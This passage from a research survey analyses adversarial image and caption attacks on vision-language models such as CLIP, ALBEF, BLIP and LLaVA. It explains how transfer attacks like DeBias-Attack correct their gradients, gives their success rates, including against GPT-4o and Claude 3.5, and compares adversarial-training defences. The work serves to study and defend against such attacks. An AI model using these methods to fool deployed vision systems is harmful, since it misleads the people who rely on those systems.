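where $R_i$ is a running average of the similarity that remains after the attack, $n_i$ is the number of times the attack has picked this encoder and n is the total number of picks. The first term favours encoders that still resist the pattern, and the second favours those that the attack has rarely tried.

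Huang and colleagues then tested the pattern on nine other CLIP encoders, again at 12/255. They defined success as the relative fall in accuracy. In text retrieval on COCO, a pattern from one source had an average success rate of 42%. The average rose to 64% with 16 sources to choose from, 70% with 32, and 72% with 64.

The variety of encoders seems to matter more than the selection rule. In zero-shot classification with 16 sources, random selection gave 67% and the scoring rule 69%. Patterns from vision transformers carried over to ResNets, but patterns from ResNets worked poorly on vision transformers. SGA shows the same tendency, with success rates of 39% from CLIP's ViT to its ResNet and 31% in the opposite direction.

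Contrastive training alone therefore doesn't make models share all their weaknesses. But the nine target encoders don't include ALBEF, TCL or BLIP, so these results don't show whether using more CLIP models to create an attack would help it work on fused models.

### Transfer to captioning

In captioning, the attacker alters only the photo, so a replaced word can't explain the result. Several groups have built attacks on ALBEF and tested them on BLIP's captions for COCO. They measured caption quality with CIDEr, which compares the phrases in a generated caption with those in human captions and gives more weight to distinctive phrases. CIDEr scores can exceed 100, and BLIP's score on clean photos is 133.3.

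| Attack built on ALBEF | Image budget | BLIP's CIDEr score |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 133.3 |
| Co-Attack | 2/255 | 125.5 |
| SGA | 2/255 | 116.0 |
| SGA, 2026 test | 8/255 (probable) | 91.2 |
| C-PGC (universal) | 12/255 | 92.5 |
| DeBias-Attack (2026) | 8/255 | 56.3 |

At the usual budget, SGA lowers the score by only 13%, to 116.0. C-PGC lowers it by 31%, to 92.5, but with a much larger budget. In the 2026 test, the two attacks do about the same damage, so the difference between these scores doesn't show that universal patterns transfer better.

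C-PGC lowers the score to 62.5 when BLIP itself is the source. DeBias-Attack, the method in the 2026 paper on surrogate-specific bias, does slightly more damage with ALBEF as the source. But it computes a new perturbation for every photo, which gives it an advantage over a universal pattern.

Attacks also affect larger systems that connect an image encoder to a language model. The X-Transfer pattern, made using 64 CLIP encoders, reduced CIDEr scores on COCO by 64% for BLIP-2 and 30% for LLaVA-7B. DeBias-Attack reports success rates of 68% on Claude 3.5 and 67% on GPT-4o, but only 11% on BLIP-2.

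The last three rates are hard to interpret. An attack counts as successful if the CLIP similarity between the new description and the photo is below the average for clean inputs. About half the descriptions of clean photos would probably also fall below that average. BLIP-2's 11% doesn't fit this definition well, so the actual threshold may have been different.

### Surrogate-specific bias

*Improving Adversarial Transferability on Vision-Language Pre-training Models via Surrogate-Specific Bias Correction* (June 2026) first examines how much of a perturbation depends on the photo and how much on the "surrogate", another word for the source model in a transfer attack.

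The experiment used CLIP's ViT version to build perturbations from three kinds of image: an ordinary photo, random noise and the average of all photos in the dataset. The last two contain almost no recognisable content. Each perturbation was then added to an ordinary photo. All three kinds worked well on CLIP's ViT version. The perturbations from noise and the average photo lost more of their effect on ALBEF and TCL than those from ordinary photos did, but they held up better on CLIP's ResNet version.

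This suggests that one part of a perturbation disrupts what the photo shows and another exploits tendencies of the source model and related models. The two CLIP models have different image architectures but the same training data and objective, so some of these tendencies may come from pretraining. But the two models also take images of the same size, while transferring an attack to ALBEF or TCL requires resizing the image, and the resizing could produce the same pattern.

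#### How DeBias-Attack works

DeBias-Attack tries to remove the part that exploits the source model. It develops one perturbation on the real photo and a reference perturbation on the average photo with a little noise. It then adds each of them to the real photo and computes two gradients, $g_m$ for the main perturbation and $g_r$ for the reference. The corrected direction is

$$d = g_m - \beta\,\frac{\max(g_m\cdot g_r,\,0)}{\|g_r\|^2}\,g_r$$

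With β at 0.9, this removes 90% of the overlap between the two gradients. For example, if $g_m$ is (1, 4) and $g_r$ is (3, 1), their dot product is 7 and the squared length of $g_r$ is 10, so the corrected direction is about (−0.9, 3.4). The first entry has changed sign, so the attack may now move that pixel value the other way.

The actual attack is a third perturbation, which follows the sum of this direction and its own gradient. After each image step, the attack chooses a replacement word to suit the new image.

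#### Does the correction cause the improvement?

The clearest test changes only β. Without the correction, attacks made on ALBEF using Flickr30K succeed 57% of the time on CLIP's ViT version. With β at 0.9, that rate rises to 70%, while the rate on TCL falls slightly, from 93% to 92%. This fits the idea that the correction removes directions that ALBEF shares with TCL but not with CLIP.

The gain may be smaller than 13 points, because the result is unusually sensitive to β. The attack's success rate on CLIP's ViT version is 66% at β = 0.8, 70% at 0.9 and 64% at 1.0. A smooth effect would probably not peak so sharply, and choosing the best β from the test results would overstate the gain. Still, every other positive value tested also beats no correction, by 4 to 10 points.

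In theory, and to a first approximation, the correction helps only if following $g_r$ would weaken the attack on the target model. If $g_r$ has no effect there, removing it makes no difference, and if $g_r$ is useful, removing it weakens the attack. That could explain the small loss on TCL. However, this calculation ignores the limit on how much each pixel can change. Under that limit, even a useless direction can interfere with a useful one, so removing it may still help.

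### Has the gap between model families narrowed?

The same paper compares DeBias-Attack with older attacks and with two from 2025, SA-AET and GLEAM. SA-AET varies the image along the attack path, and GLEAM transforms the image globally and locally. The table gives attack success rates in text retrieval on Flickr30K. The older attacks' results match a budget of 8/255, as in the PGD comparison, so the budgets are probably equal.

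| Attack | ALBEF to TCL | ALBEF to CLIP ViT | CLIP ViT to ALBEF | CLIP ViT to CLIP ResNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 24% | 11% | 3% | 13% |
| BERT-Attack | 12% | 30% | 10% | 31% |
| SGA | 87% | 37% | 23% | 54% |
| SA-AET | 96% | 56% | 36% | 71% |
| GLEAM | 96% | 67% | 52% | 79% |
| DeBias-Attack | 98% | 70% | 62% | 83% |

Newer attacks transfer between model families much more often than SGA does, apparently with the same budget. For attacks made on ALBEF, the gap in success rate between TCL and CLIP's ViT version falls from 50 points with SGA to 28 with DeBias-Attack. Part of this narrowing is unavoidable because the success rate on TCL was already close to 100% and had little room to rise.

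The asymmetry has also shrunk. SGA transfers from ALBEF to CLIP's ViT version 14 points more often than in the opposite direction. For DeBias-Attack, the difference is 9 points. On COCO, the difference falls from 20 points to 8. The decline hasn't been steady, since SA-AET has a difference of 19 points on Flickr30K.

DeBias-Attack's improved transfer from CLIP to ALBEF shows that image perturbations can also transfer between the families at this budget. The attack misleads ALBEF 62% of the time, but replacing one word does so only about 10% of the time, so the word change can't account for most of the attack's success. In tests that removed either the image changes or the word change, the image changes mattered more when attacks transferred from ALBEF to TCL, while the two contributed more equally from ALBEF to CLIP.

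DeBias-Attack isn't the best attack for every pair of models. From TCL to ALBEF, it succeeds 93% of the time, compared with 99% for SA-AET. Its success rate from ALBEF to TCL is also reported inconsistently, as 98% in the main comparison but 92% in the test of β with the same settings.

A newer attack, published by Shen and colleagues in November 2026, widens the search instead of correcting the gradient. It combines the current gradient with earlier ones in random proportions and tests the resulting directions. It also tries replacements for every word of the caption, judging each by its similarity to the whole photo and to five crops of it. They report that, on average, the attack transferred to other models more often than any other attack they compared it with.

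The attack's filter for image directions may not be very selective. It keeps any direction that produces an image scoring better than the clean photo on the attack's objective. After a few steps, the perturbed image already scores better, so a small move in almost any direction would probably pass. The gain may therefore come more from averaging over many nearby perturbations than from finding the best direction.

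The gap has clearly narrowed only at 8/255. The 2023 matrix used 2/255, and SGA's transfer from ALBEF to TCL nearly doubles between the two budgets. Testing DeBias-Attack at 2/255, with resized clean photos as a control, would show whether image attacks can also transfer between model families when the changes are much smaller.

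## What does training against attacks show about pretraining?

Training on attacked images makes CLIP, ALBEF and BLIP much harder to fool, even with CLIP's original contrastive loss, so that loss doesn't by itself make a model fragile. The biggest thing missing from ordinary pretraining is attacked examples, though the data and the exact form of the loss affect how much robustness a model gains from them.

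Defences are useful as experiments because most of them start from an existing model and change only its training. In adversarial training, each step first attacks the current model and then updates the weights θ to reduce the damage:

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_x\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} L(x+\delta;\,\theta)\Big]$$

The inner maximisation is usually a few steps of PGD. What the model learns to protect depends on the loss L.

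### TeCoA and FARE

Mao and colleagues introduced TeCoA in 2022 to fine-tune CLIP's image encoder on attacked ImageNet photos. Ordinary adversarial training with class labels would break the link between images and text, as the survey *Navigating the Trade-off* (2025) points out, so TeCoA keeps text in the loss. Write $r_\theta(x')$ for the embedding of the attacked photo and $s_j$ for the embedding of class description j, all scaled to length 1. If y is the correct class, the loss is

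$$L_{\text{TeCoA}} = -\ln\frac{\exp(r_\theta(x')\cdot s_y/\tau)}{\sum_j \exp(r_\theta(x')\cdot s_j/\tau)}$$

Apart from the temperature, this is the loss that the feature guidance attack maximises. TeCoA trains the encoder to keep it low.

FARE, from Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Robust CLIP*, uses no text or labels. It pulls the attacked photo's embedding back to where the original CLIP put the clean photo, $r_0(x)$. Cui, Guan and Zhang (2026), in *Textual Response-Aware Guidance for Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness of Vision-Language Models*, analyse this loss in a normalised form:

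$$L_{\text{FARE}} = \|r_\theta(x') - r_0(x)\|^2$$

TeCoA's loss depends on how much closer an image is to its own caption than to the others, while FARE's depends on how far the image's embedding has moved from the original. In the earlier two-dimensional example, the bus photo is at 0°, "a red bus" at 20°, "a bowl of soup" at −30° and "a dog on a beach" at 100°. Suppose training moves the photo's embedding to 40°. It is still 20° from its own caption but much farther from the soup, so with τ at 0.1 TeCoA's loss falls from 0.39 to 0.01. The photo's similarity to the dog caption rises from −0.17 to 0.50, but this adds little to TeCoA's loss because the right caption is still much closer. FARE's loss at 40° is 0.47, so training with FARE would pull the embedding back toward 0°.

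FARE also limits the change for captions that never appeared in training. For any caption embedding s of length 1,

$$|s\cdot r_\theta(x') - s\cdot r_0(x)| \le \|r_\theta(x') - r_0(x)\| = \sqrt{L_{\text{FARE}}}$$

TeCoA has no such guarantee for text outside its list of classes.

Wang, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Double Visual Defense*, tested both methods on CLIP's ViT-L/14, and the results fit this account. The table gives accuracy on ImageNet and R@1 for text retrieval on COCO, in percent.

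| Training | ImageNet, clean | ImageNet, attacked at 4/255 | COCO, clean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 75.5 | 0 (336-pixel version) | 56.4 |
| TeCoA at 2/255 | 80.1 | 35.7 | 40.3 |
| FARE at 2/255 | 74.5 | 17.4 | 53.6 |
| TeCoA at 4/255 | 74.9 | 42.5 | 32.9 |
| FARE at 4/255 | 70.8 | 35.4 | 45.9 |

At the smaller training budget, TeCoA improves clean accuracy on ImageNet but lowers CLIP's retrieval score by more than a quarter. FARE lowers it only slightly. TeCoA's advantage under attack also seems mostly limited to ImageNet. On nine other classification datasets, under the same attack, the TeCoA version trained at 4/255 averages 23% and the FARE version 24%.

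Staying close to the original embedding isn't enough to make a model robust, though. Cui and colleagues measured the share of CLIP's correct answers that stay correct under attack after fine-tuning. The share was 40% with FARE, 35% with TeCoA and 45% with AGFT, which moved the embeddings farther than either of the others. AGFT trains the encoder to reproduce the original CLIP's softened predictions on attacked photos.

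Some of these gaps come from the training recipe. TeCoA originally used two PGD steps and ten epochs, but ten steps and two epochs work better, according to *Quality Text, Robust Vision* (2025). Cui and colleagues trained TeCoA for ten epochs and FARE for two, so they probably gave TeCoA the weaker recipe. When Schlarmann and colleagues used the same settings for both, TeCoA was slightly more robust than FARE, while FARE stayed closer to CLIP's clean accuracy.

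### The same defences on ALBEF, TCL and BLIP

Tian and colleagues compared function-word de-attention, their defence for the fusion encoder, with two baselines, TeCoA and FARE. Each cell of the table gives the results with no defence, with TeCoA and with FARE, in that order. The attacks are targeted and use Flickr30K, with a perturbation limit of 2/255.

| Model | Clean R@1 | PGD success | APGD success | Masked APGD success |
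|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALBEF | 95.9 → 91.2 / 91.1 | 3% → 3% / 2% | 15% → 19% / 17% | 66% → 73% / 70% |
| TCL | 94.9 → 92.1 / 91.7 | 10% → 11% / 12% | 71% → 66% / 67% | 67% → 59% / 61% |
| BLIP | 97.2 → 90.3 / 89.7 | 25% → 19% / 20% | 63% → 59% / 67% | 50% → 49% / 55% |

After training against attacks, every model loses clean accuracy, and several attacks succeed more often. An attacker who used the best of the three attacks would do better against either defended version of ALBEF than against the original.

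Tian and colleagues suggest that adversarial training disrupts the alignment between images and text, which makes it easier to steer a photo towards a chosen wrong caption. They support this with a two-dimensional plot in which ALBEF's image and text embeddings scatter after both kinds of training. This is weak evidence because such plots distort distances. Adversarial training may instead have made the gradients more useful to the attacker, since APGD had got stuck on the undefended ALBEF.

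A third possibility, which applies only to FARE, is that it kept just the summary embedding fixed, so the patch embeddings that ALBEF's fusion encoder relies on could still change.

Most importantly, though, the training was light. Tian and colleagues lowered the perturbation budget in training to 1/255 to limit the loss of clean accuracy, and trained ALBEF for four epochs and TCL and BLIP for one each. The attacks used two or four times the training budget.

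Even this light training helped BLIP against untargeted attacks. The highest attack success rate at 2/255 fell from 78% to 48% with TeCoA and 54% with FARE, although the TeCoA version lost 16 points of clean R@1 in this test. ALBEF hardly improved. The highest rate against it was 73% before this training, 76% with TeCoA and 70% with FARE. At 4/255, PGD still succeeded at least 90% of the time on every defended version.

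### Training on attacked captions as well

A longer and stronger training run gives a clearer answer. In *Multimodal Adversarial Defense for Vision-Language Models by Leveraging One-To-Many Relationships*, Waseda, Tejero-de-Pablos and Echizen (2024) trained CLIP, ALBEF and BLIP for retrieval while attacking both the photo and the caption. In their method, multimodal adversarial training (MAT), BERT-Attack replaces one word of the caption, and then two steps of PGD alter the photo by up to 2/255. CLIP trains on its contrastive loss, while ALBEF and BLIP train on both the contrastive and matching losses. Training updates all weights, including the text encoder's.

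Training took 5,000 steps on Flickr30K or 10,000 on COCO, with 128 pairs per step and one caption per photo. That is about 22 passes over Flickr30K's training photos and 11 over COCO's.

The table gives R@1 for text retrieval on COCO. "Images" means a version of TeCoA that attacks only the photos but updates every weight.

| Model | Attacks in training | Clean | PGD | BERT-Attack | SGA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
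| CLIP | None | 66.6 | 6.8 | 36.9 | 0.1 |
| CLIP | Images | 58.0 | 51.0 | 30.6 | 9.6 |
| CLIP | Both (MAT) | 55.8 | 49.5 | 42.9 | 17.7 |
| ALBEF | None | 69.9 | 30.0 | 49.0 | 1.0 |
| ALBEF | Images | 64.8 | 49.5 | 48.5 | 14.2 |
| ALBEF | Both (MAT) | 63.9 | 60.2 | 55.4 | 31.2 |
| BLIP | None | 72.9 | 50.9 | 39.2 | 1.2 |
| BLIP | Images | 64.6 | 63.8 | 37.6 | 20.2 |
| BLIP | Both (MAT) | 66.9 | 67.8 | 54.7 | 31.3 |

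Without adversarial training, every model loses almost all of its R@1 under SGA. With MAT, CLIP keeps 32% of its clean R@1, ALBEF 49% and BLIP 47%. All three become more robust without any change to their architecture or original pretraining.

The fused models gain more than CLIP, but SGA attacks only the separate encoders. MAT trains the fusion encoder on attacked inputs too, so that encoder may recover some answers that an attack on the whole model would still change. CLIP was also trained with plain gradient descent, and the other two with AdamW. The PGD column is the least reliable, since the attack raised R@1 on BLIP trained with MAT from 66.9 to 67.8 instead of lowering it.

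#### What fine-tuning CLIP changes

CLIP has now had the same retrieval training as ALBEF and BLIP, so the rows without adversarial training help test whether its earlier lack of fine-tuning explains why altered captions misled it more often.

On Flickr30K, fine-tuning seems to explain much of that gap. The fine-tuned CLIP loses 18% of its R@1 under BERT-Attack, while Lu and colleagues report a 28% success rate on the original CLIP. ALBEF's figure is 12% in both papers. On COCO, however, the fine-tuned CLIP still loses 45%, the same as the original, while ALBEF loses 30%. BLIP loses 46%, so a fusion encoder doesn't reliably protect a model against altered captions.

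Even after fine-tuning, CLIP is more vulnerable than ALBEF to image attacks. PGD removes 87% of CLIP's R@1 on Flickr30K but only 45% of ALBEF's. This weakens the idea that CLIP is fragile to PGD because of its narrow margins, unless the attack is poorly suited to ALBEF, as weak attacks on fused models often are.

#### Do both encoders need training?

CLIP needs training on altered captions to resist attacks on captions. After training only on attacked images, BERT-Attack still cut its COCO R@1 by 47%, about as much as before. With MAT, which also trains on altered captions, the loss fell to 23%. The image-only training had also updated the text encoder, so the improvement came from the altered captions.

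Simple random edits to the captions provide most of this benefit. Waseda and colleagues compared three ways of treating the captions when training CLIP on Flickr30K, each time also attacking the photos with ten PGD steps. R@1 under SGA was 27.5 with unchanged captions, 36.0 with random synonyms, insertions, swaps and deletions, and 38.5 with BERT-Attack. The random edits also raised clean R@1 from 83.1 to 84.3, while BERT-Attack lowered it to 79.9.

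This makes sense because there are few possible one-word attacks. A ten-word caption with ten candidates per word has only 100 altered versions, so random edits can produce many of the versions an attack could choose. An image has far too many possible perturbations for random changes to do the same. The result also makes it more plausible that the random words in ALBEF's masked language modelling contribute to its resistance to BERT-Attack.

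*Revisiting the Adversarial Robustness of Vision Language Models* (Zhou, Bai and colleagues, 2024) also argues for training CLIP against attacks on images, on text and on both together. It compares its method, MMCoA, with existing defences on 15 datasets under all three kinds of attack.

Defending captions doesn't help when the attacker can't change them. In COCO captioning, where the model's only input is the photo, BLIP's CIDEr score under attack was 74.4 with MAT, 77.8 with FARE and 35.5 with no defense.

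#### More captions per photo

Using the other four human captions of each photo raised R@1 on COCO under the SGA attack from 17.7 to 21.3 for CLIP, from 31.2 to 36.2 for ALBEF and from 31.3 to 35.6 for BLIP. Clean R@1 also rose.

Part of this comes from having more data. In a separate test, increasing the original COCO pairs from 30,000 to 90,000 raised clean R@1 from 45.0 to 53.9 and R@1 under SGA from 10.8 to 16.1. But Waseda and colleagues also expanded 30,000 pairs in two ways, using the same generated photos and extra captions. Pairing each original with several partners worked slightly better than making separate one-to-one pairs (16.3 against 15.5).

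### Changing the loss while keeping the data

If ImageNet's class names are too narrow, an obvious remedy is to return to the kind of data and loss used to pretrain CLIP. AdvFLYP fine-tunes CLIP on attacked web photos and their captions, using a contrastive loss plus two terms that keep the embeddings and predictions close to the original model's.

Cui and colleagues compared it with other defences on CC3M, a web collection of captioned images. They also included two models related to CLIP. SigLIP replaces the softmax with a separate yes-or-no decision for each pair, and CoCa adds a captioning loss, as BLIP does. The table gives R@1 for text retrieval on Flickr30K, first clean and then under PGD at 2/255.

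| Fine-tuning | CLIP, ViT-B/16 | SigLIP, ViT-B/16 | CoCa, ViT-L/14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.6 / 0.3 | 88.3 / 1.0 | 89.1 / 6.9 |
| TeCoA | 69.2 / 45.0 | 71.9 / 39.4 | 76.3 / 43.5 |
| FARE | 78.7 / 52.5 | 80.7 / 51.1 | 84.9 / 61.6 |
| AdvFLYP | 75.9 / 54.0 | 76.9 / 54.2 | 80.5 / 59.2 |
| AGFT | 77.2 / 56.8 | 77.3 / 55.5 | 79.6 / 58.1 |
| TRAG | 81.1 / 58.7 | 84.2 / 62.1 | 87.0 / 67.4 |

Cui and colleagues propose TRAG, a method that penalises movement of the image embedding most heavily in directions where small changes to a text would move the text embedding.

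Before adversarial fine-tuning, all three models are fragile, despite their different objectives. CoCa keeps slightly more of its clean R@1 under attack, but it also has a larger image encoder and different pretraining data, so its captioning loss may not be the reason. After adversarial fine-tuning, the fine-tuning method affects robustness more than the model does. With TRAG, the three models keep between 72% and 77% of their clean R@1.

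The methods in each column start from the same model and use the same fine-tuning data, so this is some of the better evidence that the loss matters once training includes attacks. Replacing TeCoA's hard targets with AGFT's soft ones raises CLIP's R@1 under attack by 12 points without lowering clean accuracy. This is consistent with the suspicion that treating plausible captions as entirely wrong contributes to fragility. However, the methods may also differ in training length and attack steps, and attacks stronger than PGD could shrink the gaps.

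Fine-tuning on a modest amount of web data doesn't automatically give CLIP broader robustness than fine-tuning on ImageNet. Cui and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP's ViT-B/16 on ImageNet and on CC3M, a web dataset, using the same seven methods, and tested all the versions on 16 classification datasets. Six of the seven methods gave lower accuracy under attack with CC3M. TeCoA, one of the six, averaged 25.9% with CC3M and 30.2% with ImageNet. ImageNet has an advantage in this comparison because it is one of the 16 test sets and its labels suit classification.

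### Pretraining on attacked images from the start

Fine-tuning can only adapt features that CLIP learned without attacks. To test the effect of attacks throughout pretraining, Wang and colleagues trained ΔCLIP from scratch on DataComp-1B, a web collection of about a billion images. They used equal parts original and generated captions, and added CoCa's captioning loss to the contrastive loss. The text encoder had already been trained on clean data and stayed frozen, so of the two encoders, only the image encoder was trained against attacks.

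Attacking every image adds a lot of compute, so most of the training used small images and few attack steps:

| Stage | Image size | PGD steps | Budget | Training samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 112 px | 2 | 4/255 | 5.12 billion |
| 2 | 224 px | 3 | 4/255 | 512 million |
| 3 | 336 px | 4 | 8/255 | 128 million |

The image encoder, a ViT-H/14, cuts a 112-pixel image into only 64 patches, compared with 576 at 336 pixels. Training still took about a week on a large cluster of Google's TPU chips. The encoder processed over 2,000 times as many images as it would in two epochs of ImageNet.

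Under an attack of 4/255, ΔCLIP classified 60.0% of ImageNet photos correctly, compared with 42.5% for the best TeCoA version and 35.4% for FARE. Its clean accuracy, 74.8%, was close to the original CLIP's. Its advantage was larger on the nine other classification datasets, where it averaged 56% under attack, more than twice as much as either TeCoA or FARE. Its clean average on those datasets, 73%, matched that of the original 336-pixel CLIP.

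On a dataset of car models, for example, ΔCLIP scored 88.0% under attack and FARE scored 12.7%. Wang and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning on ImageNet makes a model overfit to that dataset. But ΔCLIP scored only 5.0% under attack on EuroSAT, a set of satellite images.

ΔCLIP's clean R@1 for text retrieval on COCO was 68.4, higher than the original CLIP's 58.0 at the same image size. Wang and colleagues didn't attack retrieval, so ΔCLIP can't be included in the comparisons with ALBEF and BLIP. Its text encoder wasn't trained on attacks, so it may be as vulnerable to altered captions as CLIP.

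The comparison also does not isolate the effect of when adversarial training takes place, because ΔCLIP has a larger encoder than the TeCoA and FARE versions, different data, generated captions and a captioning loss. Wang and colleagues report no model trained the same way as ΔCLIP but without attacks.

### Image-only against image-text pretraining

Malik, Naseer and Khan (2026) come closer to a fair test in *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models*. They put different image encoders into LLaVA and attacked the whole system, including its language model, at 8/255. The table gives average CIDEr scores on two captioning datasets and average accuracy on four question-answering datasets, before and after the attack.

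| Image encoder | Adversarial training of the encoder | Captioning | Question answering |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, ViT-L/14 | None | 100.3 / 1.1 | 54.6 / 0.0 |
| ViT-B/16 | ImageNet classification | 54.3 / 7.3 | 36.6 / 10.1 |
| FARE, ViT-L/14 | ImageNet photos, after ordinary CLIP pretraining | 87.6 / 13.0 | 48.5 / 14.2 |
| AdvXL-H | Web image-text pairs, then ImageNet classification | 82.9 / 32.9 | 44.6 / 21.3 |
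| AdvXLCLIP-L, ViT-L/14 | Web image-text pairs | 96.1 / 41.6 | 51.9 / 25.9 |

The comparison by Malik and colleagues can't separate the value of text from the value of scale. The image-only encoder does much worse than those trained on image-text pairs, and they conclude from this that adversarial pretraining must include text. But that encoder is also smaller and was trained on far less data, and the table includes no encoder trained adversarially on images alone at web scale.

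The comparison between FARE and AdvXLCLIP-L is better controlled, since both use a ViT-L/14 at 336 pixels. FARE was trained against attacks only during fine-tuning, while AdvXLCLIP-L was trained against them throughout pretraining. AdvXLCLIP-L scores three times as high on captioning under attack and is also better on clean images. Encoder size can't explain this difference, though the pretraining data might.

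AdvXLCLIP-H is a larger version of the encoder in the last row. AdvXL-H differs from it by an extra round of adversarial training on ImageNet classes, which lowered the average captioning score from 100.0 to 82.9 on clean images and from 44.2 to 32.9 under attack. Training on class labels therefore seems to remove information that captioning needs, even when the training includes attacks. This comparison supports the claim about text better than the one with the small ViT-B/16 does.

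Robustness also has to start in the image encoder. When Malik and colleagues trained LLaVA against attacks with ordinary CLIP as its image encoder, its average captioning score on clean images fell from 100.3 to 54.8, and its score under the strong attack was zero. Wang and colleagues saw a similar failure. With AdvXLCLIP-L as the image encoder, the same kind of training raised the captioning score under attack from 41.6 to 43.5. The later layers, like a fusion encoder, apparently can't repair features that the attacker fully controls.

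### Objective, data or missing attacks?

There is strong evidence that the contrastive loss alone doesn't explain why these models are vulnerable to attacks. TeCoA uses that loss to make CLIP more robust, and ΔCLIP learned robust features from random weights with the same loss plus a captioning term. CoCa's captioning loss and the matching losses of ALBEF and BLIP didn't make those models robust when they were trained without attacks.

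The objective may still matter, because a defence can work without revealing what caused the weakness. One loss may leave a model somewhat more fragile than another, as the AGFT results suggest for hard and soft targets. But adding attacks to training has a far larger effect than changing the loss. On Flickr30K, TeCoA raises CLIP's R@1 under PGD from 0.3 to 45.0, and the best of the other losses in that comparison adds another 14 points.

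More data can't replace attacked examples either. The original CLIP was trained on 400 million image-text pairs and still scores zero on attacked ImageNet photos. But once training includes attacks, the data seem to determine how far the protection extends. FARE holds up reasonably well on ImageNet, which it was trained on, but poorly on cars and aircraft. ΔCLIP is far more robust on both.
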